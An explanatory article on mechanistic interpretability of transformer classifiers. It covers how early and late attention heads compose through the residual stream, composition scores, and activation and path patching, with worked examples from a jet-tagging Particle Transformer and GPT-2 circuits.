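# Minimal circuits linking early and late attention heads in neural network classifiers

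## Attention heads, classifiers and circuits

A transformer classifier is a neural network that assigns a collection of items, such as the patches of an image or the particles from a collision, to one of a fixed list of classes. Its attention heads move information between items. Even a small model has a dozen or more heads, and training does not assign them explicit roles or label what they do. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer trained networks, partly to find out which heads a given decision depends on and how those heads pass information to one another.

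When protons collide at the Large Hadron Collider, much of the debris comes out in jets, which are narrow sprays of particles, and physicists want to know what kind of particle started each jet. In *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Rai and Ganguly (2026) trained a small transformer to tell jets that began with a top quark from ordinary jets that began with a light quark or a gluon. The ordinary ones are called QCD jets, after quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the strong force. The model has four main layers with four heads in each. Of these sixteen heads, Rai and Ganguly identified a set of six that produces the "top quark" classification. The six don't all work independently, since one first-layer head feeds four of the other five.

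### Inside a layer

A transformer works on a list of vectors, one for each item, and each slot in the list is called a position. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced an image model in which each item is a square patch of pixels. In the Particle Transformer, from *Particle Transformer for Jet Tagging* (Qu, Li and Qian, 2022), each item is a particle described by a few numbers, such as its energy and direction, and a jet typically contains 10 to 100 particles. Rai and Ganguly used a scaled-down Particle Transformer whose vectors have 128 entries.

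Each layer consists of attention heads, which carry information between positions, followed by a feed-forward block, a small network that processes each position separately.

A head starts by multiplying the vector at each position by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value. The dot product of the query at position *i* with the key at position *j* is a score for how much *i* should draw on *j*. A softmax, which exponentiates the scores and divides by their total, turns them into positive weights that add up to one. The head then averages the values with those weights and multiplies the result by a fourth learned matrix, the output matrix. In symbols, following *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer:

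$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad a_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j$$

$d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing with that length. If a particle's scaled scores against three particles are 2, 0 and 0, the weights are roughly 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, so the head mostly copies what the value matrix extracts from the first particle. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that this operation has two separable parts. Queries and keys determine where the head gets information from, while the value and output matrices determine what information it moves and in what form that information arrives.

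The Particle Transformer adds one term to each attention score before the softmax. A small network computes this term from the two particles' angular separation, their combined mass, and two measures of how they share momentum. A head can therefore favour heavy pairs, for example, without having to work out their mass from two separate vectors.

*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews evidence that a trained model's attention weights do not reliably explain its decisions. In 2019 Jain and Wallace showed that very different attention patterns could leave a model's predictions unchanged, and Serrano and Smith found that deleting heavily attended words often made little difference, while deleting lightly attended ones sometimes severely degraded the output. Researchers turned instead to switching heads off, which is easy because each head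 computes its output separately from its neighbours. Michel and colleagues did this to the 144 heads of the language model BERT and found that most contributed very little on their own.

What a head does with its output matters most for everything that follows. It does not overwrite the vector at a position but adds to it. The running vector is the residual stream, and after layer $\ell$ it is

$$x_i^{(\ell)} = x_i^{(0)} + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\Big(\sum_{h} a_{h,i}^{(k)} + m_i^{(k)}\Big)$$

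where $x_i^{(0)}$ is the initial embedding of item *i*, $a_{h,i}^{(k)}$ is the output of head *h* in layer *k*, and $m_i^{(k)}$ is the output of that layer's feed-forward block. Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, write the same sum, one layer at a time, for image classifiers. For the jet model it means that each particle's vector at the end of the fourth layer is a sum of 21 terms: one embedding, sixteen head outputs and four feed-forward outputs. When people say that a head "writes" to the stream, they mean that it adds its term, and a later component "reads" by applying its own matrices to the total.

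Two things complicate this sum. First, the terms are not independent, because a later head computes its term from a stream that already contains the earlier ones. Removing a first-layer head doesn't change what the other heads in its layer compute, but it may change all the later terms. This dependence makes links between heads possible. Second, layer normalisation rescales a vector to a standard mean and spread. Elhage and colleagues set it aside as a simplification, but it is harder to ignore in the Particle Transformer, which normalises once before the heads and again after them. The combined output of a layer's four heads is therefore rescaled jointly before it enters the stream. The sum still holds if $a_h$ stands for a head's share after that rescaling, but the size of the share then depends on what the other three heads produced.

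### From many vectors to one verdict

After the last layer, the model still has a vector for every patch or particle, and these must be reduced to one answer. The simplest way is pooling, which usually means averaging the final vectors over all positions. The other common way is to add a class token, an extra learned vector that corresponds to no part of the input and collects information from the other positions. Dosovitskiy and colleagues put it at the front of the sequence before the first layer, so heads in every layer can write to it, and they use its final state as the summary of the image.

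A linear layer then turns the summary vector into one number per class, called a logit, and a softmax converts the logits into probabilities. For OpenCLIP, which matches images to captions, Żukowska and colleagues instead compute each logit as the dot product between the vector for the image and the vector for a text label.

The Particle Transformer adds the class token only after the last particle layer, in two further class-attention blocks. In these blocks, the token alone supplies the query and gathers information from all the particles. The sixteen heads counted above do not include the heads in these two blocks, so none of the sixteen writes to the class token. These sixteen heads can affect the classification only through the particle vectors, which the class-attention blocks later read.

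Most methods for studying attention heads come from work on language models that predict the next word. A language model such as GPT-2 makes a prediction at every position, over a vocabulary of some 50,000 word pieces. A classifier assigns each input one label, chosen from two in Rai and Ganguly's case and ten in the dataset of Qu and colleagues. This makes the output simpler to score, but it is harder to say where in a jet a head acts. In a sentence, a researcher can examine what a head does at the second occurrence of a name. The particles of a jet form an unordered set of varying size, so no position plays the same role from one jet to the next, and the natural unit of study is the whole head across all positions.

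The bigger difference is in the inputs. To find out what carries a piece of information, researchers compare an ordinary input with a matched one that lacks it, and such pairs are easy to make in language. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which a competent model completes with "Mary". Putting three unrelated names in the three name slots keeps the sentence grammatical but leaves no right answer. An image has no single token to swap, so Żukowska and colleagues cut out the object and had a second model fill in plausible background, removing a zebra, for example, but leaving the savanna looking undisturbed. Rai and Ganguly replaced a jet's particles with those of another jet from the same batch. Both substitutions are less clean than swapping a name, and any measurement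 based on the comparison also reflects whatever else they changed.

### Two ways to score a decision

The logit difference is the model's score for one class minus its score for the other. Suppose a jet gets a logit of 2.0 for "top" and −1.0 for "QCD". The logit difference is 3.0, which means odds of about 20 to 1 for "top", or a probability of 0.95. If switching off a head reduces the difference to 1.0, the odds fall to 2.7 to 1 and the probability to 0.73.

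Rai and Ganguly write the logit difference as $\log p_{\mathrm{top}} - \log p_{\mathrm{QCD}}$, which is the same quantity because the softmax divides both classes by the same total, and the total cancels. The logit difference is preferable to the probability because probabilities flatten out near one. A fall in logit difference from 6 to 5 barely moves the probability (0.998 to 0.993), while a fall from 1 to 0 takes it from 0.73 to 0.50, even though a head may have removed the same amount of evidence in both cases. With more than two classes, researchers have to choose which classes to compare. Żukowska and colleagues use the logit difference for their target class rather than a distance between whole probability distributions because, they argue, it corresponds directly to the decision boundary.

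AUC, short for area under the curve, is the probability that the classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. It depends only on the order of the scores, not their size. For example, if two top jets have logit differences of 3 and 1, and two QCD jets have 2 and −1, the top jet scores higher in three of the four top–QCD pairs (all but 1 against 2), so the AUC is 0.75.

Rai and Ganguly's full model has an AUC of 0.9793, so it scores the top jet above the background jet in about 98 pairs out of 100. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, already 51% of the full model's, so the percentage of AUC recovered overstates performance. AUC also averages over every possible threshold, whereas a physicist works at one. Background jets outnumber signal jets by orders of magnitude, so Qu and colleagues also report background rejection, the inverse of the share of background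 jets accepted when the classifier keeps a set share of the signal.

The two measures can give different results for the same head. Adding 5 to all four logit differences in the example leaves the AUC at 0.75. A head that pushes every jet towards "top" by the same amount therefore looks important when judged by the logit difference but does not change the AUC. Rai and Ganguly rank single heads by the logit difference, averaged over top jets only, and score whole sets of heads by AUC. A high rank therefore does not by itself show that a head helps to separate the classes.

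### What a circuit claims

The model can be drawn as a graph, with a node for each component and an arrow from each component to every later one that can take its output as input. The jet model's sixteen heads have 96 possible arrows from an earlier layer to a later one, and 65,536 possible subsets. A circuit is a claim that a particular part of this graph is responsible for a specified behaviour.

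Researchers studied circuits in image networks before applying the idea to attention heads. In that earlier work, circuits were connections between features, meaning directions in a network's internal space that stand for something recognisable, such as a curve or an ear. Elhage and colleagues then worked out how heads combine in toy language models of one or two layers. Wang and colleagues set the pattern for studying circuits of heads in a real model. They studied how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, completes the sentence about Mary and John, and identified a circuit of 26 heads in seven groups. Roughly, some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice, others use that signal to steer attention away from "John", and a last group copies the remaining name to the output. On average, the full model favours the right name by a logit difference of 3.56. With every head outside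 the circuit knocked out, the result is within 0.46 of that, so the circuit retains 87% of the full effect.

Wang and colleagues also proposed formal tests for claims of this kind, and classifier studies have borrowed from them. Żukowska and colleagues check that their circuits preserve accuracy, and Rai and Ganguly run a sufficiency test and what they call a partial test of minimality. Following Wang and colleagues, who did not intervene on the feed-forward blocks, Rai and Ganguly select only among heads and leave the rest of the network running. Their six heads therefore still depend on the embedding, the feed-forward blocks and the class-attention blocks.

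Proposing a minimal circuit means claiming that its components suffice for the behaviour, that each one is needed, and that they are connected as drawn. Components can suffice without all being needed. For example, the whole model suffices for its own behaviour, and a sufficient circuit still suffices when idle heads are added. If two heads carry the same signal, the model can lose either one without a change in behaviour, so a researcher who removes them one at a time will wrongly conclude that neither matters. A component is therefore needed only relative to a stated set of other components that are still in place.

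Removal tests are least effective at showing whether heads are connected. Suppose that switching off either head A in the first layer or head B in the last layer ruins the classification. This could happen because B uses A's output and passes the result on. It could also happen if A and B never interact but add separate pieces of evidence to the particle vectors, both of which the class-attention blocks require. Distinguishing these cases takes path patching, in which the researcher changes A's output only as B receives it and measures the effect on the class score.

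## How a late head reads what an early head wrote

Each head adds its output to the residual stream, and that output is still one term of the sum when a head several layers later computes its queries, keys and values from the stream. Elhage and colleagues treat the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. A signal stays in the stream until a later component cancels it by writing its negative, and they report hints that some heads and neurons do this.

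Whether a late head picks up an early head's signal depends on the directions the early head writes along and the late head reads along. In GPT-2 small, the stream has 768 entries, but each head works internally with only 64 numbers, so it can write along at most 64 independent directions and read along at most 64. If the early head's write directions are at right angles to the late head's read directions, the late head's matrices turn the early head's output into zero and the heads do not interact. If the directions overlap, part of the signal gets through, and multiplying the writing matrix by the reading matrix shows how much. Elhage and colleagues call this product "virtual weights" because it acts like a direct connection between two layers, however many others lie between them.

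### Queries, keys and values

Two combined matrices describe what a head does. Leaving out the constant scaling, its attention score is $x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j$, where $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$. Its output is $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$ applied to the average of the vectors it attends to. Now split the stream that a late head receives at position *i* into the early head's output $e_i$ and everything else, $r_i$. The late head's score becomes

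$$(r_i + e_i)^\top W_{QK}\,(r_j + e_j) = r_i^\top W_{QK}\, r_j + r_i^\top W_{QK}\, e_j + e_i^\top W_{QK}\, r_j + e_i^\top W_{QK}\, e_j$$

The term $r_i^\top W_{QK}\, e_j$ is **key composition**. The early head's output at position *j* changes how strongly the late head attends to *j* from position *i*, and this effect depends on the matrix product $W_{QK}^{\text{late}} W_{OV}^{\text{early}}$. The standard example is the induction head, which continues a repeated passage in a language model's input. Suppose a text contains "A B" and later "A" again. At B's position, an early head writes that the previous token was A. At the second A, the late head forms a query that matches this information, so it attends to B and copies it as the prediction. Without the early head, the late head would have no way to find B, because B itself does not resemble A.

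A modest change in a key can redirect a lot of attention because the softmax exponentiates the scores. Scaled scores of 2, 0 and 0 gave weights of 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11 in the earlier example. If an early head's output adds 2 to the second particle's score, the weights become 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06.

In **query composition**, the term $e_i^\top W_{QK}\, r_j$, the early head changes the late head's query at position *i*. The product is $(W_{QK}^{\text{late}})^\top W_{OV}^{\text{early}}$, with the late head's matrix transposed because the early head's output now enters on the query side. In the "Mary and John" circuit, the signal that "John" has occurred twice reaches the name-copying heads through their queries.

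**Value composition** leaves the late head's attention pattern alone and changes what the head moves. Its product is $W_{OV}^{\text{late}} W_{OV}^{\text{early}}$, and the contribution to position *i* is

$$\sum_j \sum_k A^{\text{late}}_{ij}\, A^{\text{early}}_{jk}\; W_{OV}^{\text{late}} W_{OV}^{\text{early}}\, x_k$$

The early head moves information from *k* to *j*, and the late head moves it from *j* to *i*, so together they act like a single extra head that moves it from *k* to *i*. In a jet, for example, an early head could add up the energy of each particle's neighbours and store the total at that particle, and a late head could then move that total to another position.

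The remaining term, $e_i^\top W_{QK}\, e_j$, has the early head on both sides of the score. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, proves that its normalised strength cannot exceed that of either one-sided term, so it opens no route that the other two lack. (This is a different Wang from the one who led the study of the GPT-2 circuit.)

The three cases can occur together, since one early output can enter a late head's queries, keys and values at once. But in the Particle Transformer, an early head can influence only part of a late head's attention score, because the score includes an extra term for each pair of particles that no head's output can change.

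### A score for the match

The raw size of a product is a poor measure of a link, because it grows with the size of either matrix. Elhage and colleagues therefore divide it by the sizes of the two:

$$C = \frac{\lVert R\,W \rVert_F}{\lVert R \rVert_F\, \lVert W \rVert_F}$$

$W$ is the early head's $W_{OV}$ and $R$ is the late head's reading matrix. The Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) uses this one formula for the scores in all three cases, with $R$ equal to $W_{QK}^\top$ for queries, $W_{QK}$ for keys and $W_{OV}$ for values.

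Take a stream with only two entries and an early head that writes only to the first of them. One late head reads the first entry and another reads the second:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R_{\text{aligned}} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R_{\text{orthogonal}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 3 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

For the aligned pair, the product has a single non-zero entry, 6, so the score is 6 / (3 × 2) = 1. For the orthogonal pair, the product is all zeros, so the score is 0. Doubling either matrix in a pair doesn't change the score.

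Real heads read and write along many directions at once, which makes the score less intuitive. Wang shows that $C^2$ is a weighted average of the squared cosines between every direction the reader responds to and every direction the writer uses, with more weight on the stronger directions. The score reaches 1 only when each head uses a single direction and the two coincide, so a high score indicates a selective match rather than a complete one. For example, if both matrices are the 2 × 2 identity, the late head reads everything the early head writes, yet the score is only $\sqrt{2}/(\sqrt{2}\cdot\sqrt{2}) \approx 0.71$.

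Chance would also give that value, 0.71. Randomly rotating either head's directions in a stream with $d$ entries gives an average $C^2$ of exactly $1/d$, so the chance level of $C$ is about 0.036 for GPT-2 small and about 0.088 for a stream of 128 entries like the jet model's. Two heads that used the same 64 directions with equal strength would score only 0.125. A composition score of 0.1 can therefore be strong evidence of alignment or almost none, depending on the model's width, and scores from different models are not comparable without the chance level for each.

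*formalizing composition*, an essay on how to measure such links, introduces the ratio as a first candidate, to be checked against properties that any good measure should have. For keys, the formula uses the full $W_{QK}$ as the reading matrix instead of $W_K$ alone, because a direction in the key that no query ever matches contributes nothing to the attention score and should not count.

### What the weights leave open

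A high score means that the late head could read the early head's output, but for several reasons it may not do so on real inputs.

Layer normalisation is the easiest to handle. Subtracting the mean and applying the learned multipliers work the same way for every input, so Wang absorbs both steps into the reading matrices before scoring. The standard deviation, however, differs for every vector. Dividing by it rescales everything a late head reads at one position by the same factor, which leaves the ranking of its possible sources unchanged but makes the strength of each link vary with the input. These variations multiply over a chain of several heads. The Particle Transformer's second normalisation, which comes after the heads, would need the same treatment in the writing matrices.

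Feed-forward blocks are a further problem because the composition score covers only the direct path from the early head's term in the sum to the late head. Every block in between also reads that term and adds something that depends on it, perhaps the same information in new directions or a partial cancellation. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) found that a signal written before a language model's second layer keeps about a tenth of its direction by the output, compared with up to eight tenths for one written in the last third of the layers. Oskin also tested connections between components in the middle of the network. When he described the writer in terms of the output vocabulary and the reader in terms of its own layer, the correlation was −0.02, which looks like no connection. When he described both in the reader's terms, it was +0.28, and the real connections outperformed random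 ones of equal size in 76% of cases. A low score may therefore mean only that the researcher compared the two heads in the wrong coordinates.

*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) corrects for the intervening layers by multiplying the early head's $W_{OV}$ by a matrix that approximates what they do to a signal. It then scores how well the result aligns with the direction that a late "decision head" reads in its keys. Across four language models, replacing activations had larger effects on the answer in the groups of layers that scored well. This agreement is encouraging, but it holds for broad regions of layers rather than individual pairs of heads, and the paper itself relies on the replacement experiments for its causal claim.

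The score does not depend on the inputs or the attention patterns, so two heads can be perfectly aligned for value composition even if the late head never attends to a position where the early one has written anything useful. A link can also be active all the time and have nothing to do with the task. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) traced which earlier heads feed each head of the "Mary and John" circuit. Two first-layer heads that respond to repeated words ranked at the top almost every time, but they ranked just as high on control sentences with three unrelated names, none of them repeated. These heads write at every position in any sentence, so the paper does not treat their rank as evidence that the circuit uses them to detect the second "John". This false positive is easy to miss because first-layer heads are a natural place to look for an early signal.

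Composition scores reflect real links in some cases where researchers already know which heads work together. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) tracked the key-composition scores between first-layer and second-layer heads as a small language model trained. Some first-layer heads learned to attend to the previous token, and some second-layer heads became induction heads. In the later stages of training, the induction heads' scores with the other first-layer heads dropped.

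### A map of every pair of heads

Wang computed the score for every pair of heads in seven language models, without choosing a task beforehand. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs in which one head comes from an earlier layer than the other. Scoring queries, keys and values separately gives 28,512 candidate links.

Comparing each score with the chance level turned out to be nearly useless for picking links, because training moves most pairs of heads away from chance, not just the linked ones. In an untrained network, only 2 or 3% of pairs score more than two standard deviations above chance, about as many as expected. In trained GPT-2 small, 47% do, and many others score far below chance, which means that the two heads are closer to orthogonal than random directions would be. For value composition, 65% of pairs are below chance and 25% above, and Wang leaves the reason open.

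Wang instead asks which pairs stand out among other trained pairs of the same kind. He groups the candidates by type of composition and by the number of layers between the two heads, and within each group he computes

$$z = \frac{C - \text{median}}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of a score from the group's median. The factor 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation. The ordinary mean and standard deviation are unsuitable here because the strongest links inflate the standard deviation, which makes those links look less unusual. When Wang used the mean and standard deviation instead, 61% of the selected links disappeared.

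Each $z$ gives a *p*-value, the probability of a score at least that high if the pair were an ordinary member of its group. With thousands of tests, some small *p*-values will occur by chance, so Wang uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to limit the expected share of false positives among the selected links to 5%. The procedure sorts the *m* *p*-values of one type from smallest to largest, finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th value is at most $0.05\,k/m$, and keeps the first *k* links. With 9,504 candidates and about 350 kept, the last link needs a *p*-value below roughly 0.0018, or a $z$ of about 2.9. The actual cut-offs lay between 2.8 and 3.2.

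The procedure selected 1,051 links, just under 4% of the candidates. Perhaps fifty of them are false positives, here meaning pairs whose scores are unremarkable for their group. The 5% limit does not protect against links that are geometrically exceptional but play no part in the model's computation. The method also assumes that real links are rare in each group. If most pairs at some distance were connected, the median would rise and the test would miss most of them.

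Of the head pairs that span the whole network, from the first layer to the twelfth, 12.5% have at least one selected link, compared with 6.4% of pairs in adjacent layers. Heads in the first layer tend to be orthogonal to those in the next seven layers and aligned with those in the last two, so their output seems to be used mainly at the end of the network.

Wang then drew a graph of the selected links and ran a standard clustering algorithm on it, which produced five groups of heads. One group of 30 contained all five of the heads that behave most clearly as induction heads. For each of these five, the earlier head that ranked highest as a source for its keys was a known previous-token head in the fifth layer. This is a success for the procedure, which used only the model's weights and not its behaviour.

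To test the group, Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy of them. A model that can copy can predict only the second half, and the average loss fell from 12.61 on the first half to 0.21 on the second. He then froze the outputs of all 30 heads at their average values, which removed 94.7% of the gain from repetition. Freezing five random sets with the same number of heads in each layer removed a median of 1.9%. Freezing the group also raised loss on ordinary text by 0.51, so the group does more than copy.

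Freezing only the five induction heads destroyed 60.8% of the gain. Freezing the other 25 heads instead destroyed 72.9%, although freezing the previous-token head alone destroyed only 1.9% and freezing the remaining 24 destroyed 13.5%. Apparently the previous-token head and the other 24 can largely compensate for each other when one or the other is frozen.

The same experiment on five further models gave less uniform results. The last two columns show random heads matched layer by layer, and random heads from outside the group matched only in number. (The GPT-2 small row uses a fresh draw of random sets, hence 2.9% instead of 1.9%.)

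| Model | Heads in group | Gain lost: group | Gain lost: random, matched by layer | Gain lost: random, matched by number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 | 94.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 32 | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |
| Pythia-160m | 25 | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |

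The result is clear for the two smaller GPT-2 models. In GPT-Neo, removing almost any set of that many heads ruins copying, and Wang reports this result as a caveat, not as evidence. In Pythia-2.8B, the group contains 443 of 1,024 heads (43%), so many that half of the layer-matched "random" set had to come from the group itself. Only the last column is informative for this model, and a group that large hardly narrows down where copying happens.

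The ablation has a more basic limitation as evidence about links, because Wang removed heads rather than the connections between them. It shows that a group of heads identified from the weights contains the machinery for copying, but the result would have been the same if some of the 1,051 links carried no signal. Wang acknowledges that the map shows potential connections rather than actual signal flow.

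### One task, solved with and without a link

*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) studies a model small enough to inspect completely. It reduces the "Mary and John" task to sequences of symbols. Each sequence has a start marker, two different names, a repeat of one of them and a closing marker, after which the model must produce the name that was not repeated. With six names, only 60 sequences are possible. The model's stream has eight entries, and the model has no feed-forward blocks or normalisation, so most of the complications above do not arise. Adhikari trained it on all 60 sequences at once, so perfect accuracy means that the model has fitted the complete task, with no unseen cases left to test.

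A model with one layer and one head fails, giving each of the two names a probability of about a half, because the head copies both names and cannot distinguish the repeated name from the other.

A one-layer model with two heads gets every sequence right. Both heads read the same stream, so neither can use the other's output, and the model has to solve the task by adding the two outputs. Adhikari compared each head's output with the directions for the correct and the incorrect name. The first head's output lay closest to their sum, "correct + incorrect", and the second's lay closest to their difference, "correct − incorrect". If the first head adds 1 to both names while the second adds 1 to the correct name and subtracts 1 from the incorrect one, the correct name totals 2 and the incorrect name 0. The trained model is less tidy, and Adhikari notes that the second head's output also points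 partly along the sum, but the two heads still have clearly different roles.

A model with two layers of one head each performs comparably, but by a different method. In the first layer, the third name's position attends to different earlier names depending on which one the third name repeats, gathering information that the second layer can use. To find out how the second head used this information, Adhikari removed the first head's contribution from the second head's queries, keys and values, one at a time. Accuracy fell by about 100 percentage points when it was removed from the queries, 93 from the values and 27 from the keys.

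In the October 2025 abstract, Adhikari described this result as the model composing information through "query-value interactions", but the abstract in the ACL 2026 proceedings (Adhikari, 2026) reads "primarily through query-key interactions". The later wording might be shorthand for the attention score, which depends on both queries and keys. If it instead names two of the three kinds of composition, the measurements don't support it. Query and value composition is the better description because keys mattered least by a wide margin.

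Training led the two-layer model to a composed solution, although an additive one was available. Adhikari points out that if the second head had ignored the first, the model would have been equivalent to the one-layer solution, with each head writing to its own four dimensions of the stream.

Finding an important early head and an important late head is not enough to show that they are linked, even where the architecture allows a link. Adhikari could show a link because he removed the first head's output from one input of the second head and left the rest of the model intact. Path patching is the equivalent experiment in a model with sixteen heads, feed-forward blocks and normalisation.

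## Tracing a path between two heads by patching

In a network larger than Adhikari's, an early head's signal also reaches the late head through the components between them, so isolating one connection takes several runs of the model. Activation patching, the simplest form of patching, leaves these indirect routes open, while path patching blocks them.

A made-up model with three heads is enough to show the difference. Early head A writes a number $a$. Relay head B reads it and writes $b = 0.5a$. Late head C reads both and writes $c = a + 2b$. The class score is C's output plus a little that comes straight from A:

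$$s = c + 0.2a$$

Suppose that $a$ is 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. The clean run gives $b = 0.5$, $c = 2$ and $s = 2.2$, and the corrupted run gives zero for all three. A unit change in $a$ therefore changes $c$ by 2, 1 directly and 1 through B, and changes the score by 2.2.

### Activation patching

1. Run the model on the clean input. Store every head's output and the class score.
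2. Run it on the corrupted input and store the class score.
3. Run it on the corrupted input again, but replace one head's output with its stored clean value. Freeze nothing, so that every later component recomputes.
4. Read off the new class score.

The usual summary is the recovery score, the share of the gap between the corrupted and the clean result that the patch closes:

$$R = \frac{s_{\text{patched}} - s_{\text{corrupted}}}{s_{\text{clean}} - s_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

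A value of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that it restored the clean result. A negative value means that the patch moved the score further from the clean result, and a value above 1 means that it overshot. Neither is necessarily a mistake. For example, if a fourth head, D, reads $a$ and subtracts $0.5a$ from the score, the clean score drops to 1.7. Patching only C then gives a score of 2 and a recovery of 1.18, because D is still running on the corrupted input and subtracts nothing. Patching only D gives a score of −0.5 and a recovery of −0.29.

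Heads like D exist in real models. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) gave GPT-2 medium a list of coloured objects and asked for the colour of one of them. Replacing the outputs of certain heads with outputs from a different question raised the model's preference for the right colour by 1 to 3%, so those heads had been slightly reducing it.

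Without D, patching A recovers 1.00, patching B 0.45 and patching C 0.91. These scores sum to 2.36, more than 1, because the same signal passes through several heads, so a head's recovery score is not its share of the total effect.

Patching A also moves C's output from 0 to 2, but this does not prove that C reads A directly. If we remove the direct path from A to C and have C write $4b$, patching A still moves C by 2 and the score by 2.2. Patching B would reveal the change, since it now raises the score by 2 instead of 1. But this works only because B is the sole relay and everything is linear. A real network has many possible relays, and their effects cannot simply be subtracted.

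Researchers also patch in the other direction, inserting corrupted values into a clean run and measuring the loss. Both directions give the same result in the three-head model, but they may not in a real one. If two heads are redundant, restoring one repairs a corrupted run, but corrupting only one doesn't damage a clean run.

### Path patching

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching in their study of the "Mary and John" circuit, and Merullo and colleagues describe it as four runs. With A as the sender and C as the receiver:

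1. Run the model on the clean input and store every head's output.
2. Run it on the corrupted input and store every head's output and the class score.
3. Run it on the corrupted input again with A's output replaced by its clean value. Freeze all the heads after A, except C, at their stored corrupted values. Let C recompute from what now reaches it, and store the result.
4. Run it on the corrupted input once more, with A back at its corrupted value, and replace only C's output with the result from step 3. Let everything after C recompute, and read off the class score.

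In step 3, $a$ is 1 and B stays at 0, so C writes 1. In step 4, patching that 1 into an otherwise corrupted run gives a score of 1. The direct path from A to C therefore accounts for 1 of the 2.2. If B had been recomputed in step 3, C would have written 2 and the direct path would have looked twice as strong. In the altered model, where C writes $4b$, the same procedure correctly gives 0. Step 4 is necessary because A's clean value also feeds directly into the class score in step 3, which would add another 0.2.

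| Clean signal inserted | C's output | Score | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, everything later recomputes | 2 | 2.2 | 1.00 |
| B, everything later recomputes | 1 | 1.0 | 0.45 |
| C, everything later recomputes | 2 | 2.0 | 0.91 |
| A as seen by C, B frozen | 1 | 1.0 | 0.45 |
| A as seen by B, and B as seen by C | 1 | 1.0 | 0.45 |
| A as seen by the class score | 0 | 0.2 | 0.09 |

The last three rows show the effects of the three separate routes from A to the score, which add up to 2.2. In a network with softmaxes and feed-forward blocks, the routes interact, so the sum may not match the total effect.

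Published path patching is often less strict than this. Merullo and colleagues follow Wang and colleagues in freezing only the heads and letting the feed-forward blocks recompute. If B were a feed-forward block, their procedure would give 2 for C's output, not 1. A "direct" effect in such a study means that the signal passed through no other head, though it may have passed through several feed-forward blocks. Rai and Ganguly do not freeze even the heads in between when they measure one head's path effect on another, so where a relay exists, their figure also corresponds to the 2.

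Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri (2026), in *Patch-Effect Graph Kernels for LLM Interpretability*, define a measure of mediation that needs no freezing. They patch an early component alone, then together with a later one, and treat any extra recovery as a sign that the later one mediates the effect. In the three-head model, patching A already brings C to its clean value, so patching C as well adds nothing. The measure is therefore 0, even though C carries 2.0 of the 2.2. Holding C at its corrupted value while patching A would reduce A's effect to 0.2, showing that C mediates the other 2.0.

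Path patching can also test a claim about many paths at once. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) presents a version in which the researcher lists the paths that are supposed to matter. Each path from input to output gets its own copy of the input. The listed paths receive the ordinary input, and all the others receive a different one. If the list is right, the output should not change.

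One test examined the induction heads of a language model with two layers of eight heads and no feed-forward blocks. In the standard account, a previous-token head supplies the keys for these heads. A score of 0% meant a hypothesis did no better than treating the induction heads as irrelevant, and 100% meant it reproduced the model's loss on every token. The claim that the keys depend only on the previous-token head scored about 53%. Combining it with equally simple claims about queries and values gave 28%. Allowing the first-layer heads to process the token at their own position as well raised the combined score to 49%. The link from the previous-token head is therefore real, but the induction heads in this model also depend on much that the standard account omits.

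### Working backwards from the score

Merullo and colleagues, again following Wang and colleagues, find heads A, B and C by working backwards from the output. They path-patch every head to the output, one at a time, and keep those with the largest effects as receivers. They then path-patch every earlier head to these receivers, keep the strongest, and repeat until they have accounted for the behaviour.

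In the three-head model, the first round gives direct effects on the score of 2 for C, 0.2 for A and 0 for B, so a cut-off of 0.5 keeps only C. In the second round, A and B each move the score by 1 through C when the other is frozen. The third round shows that A feeds B. The search misses only A's small direct effect on the score. Stopping after the first round would have missed B entirely, because all of its influence runs through C.

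For the question about coloured objects, the first round of patching found heads late in GPT-2 medium that copy a colour to the output. Patching the queries of those heads led to three heads near the middle of the network that collect information from the question. Patching the values of these three heads led to earlier heads that detect the second mention of the object. To check the middle stage, Merullo and colleagues blocked the three heads' attention to the question. Accuracy fell from 49.6% to 35%, about what the model would get by guessing among the three colours on the list. When they blocked three random heads from the same layers instead, accuracy was 49.9%.

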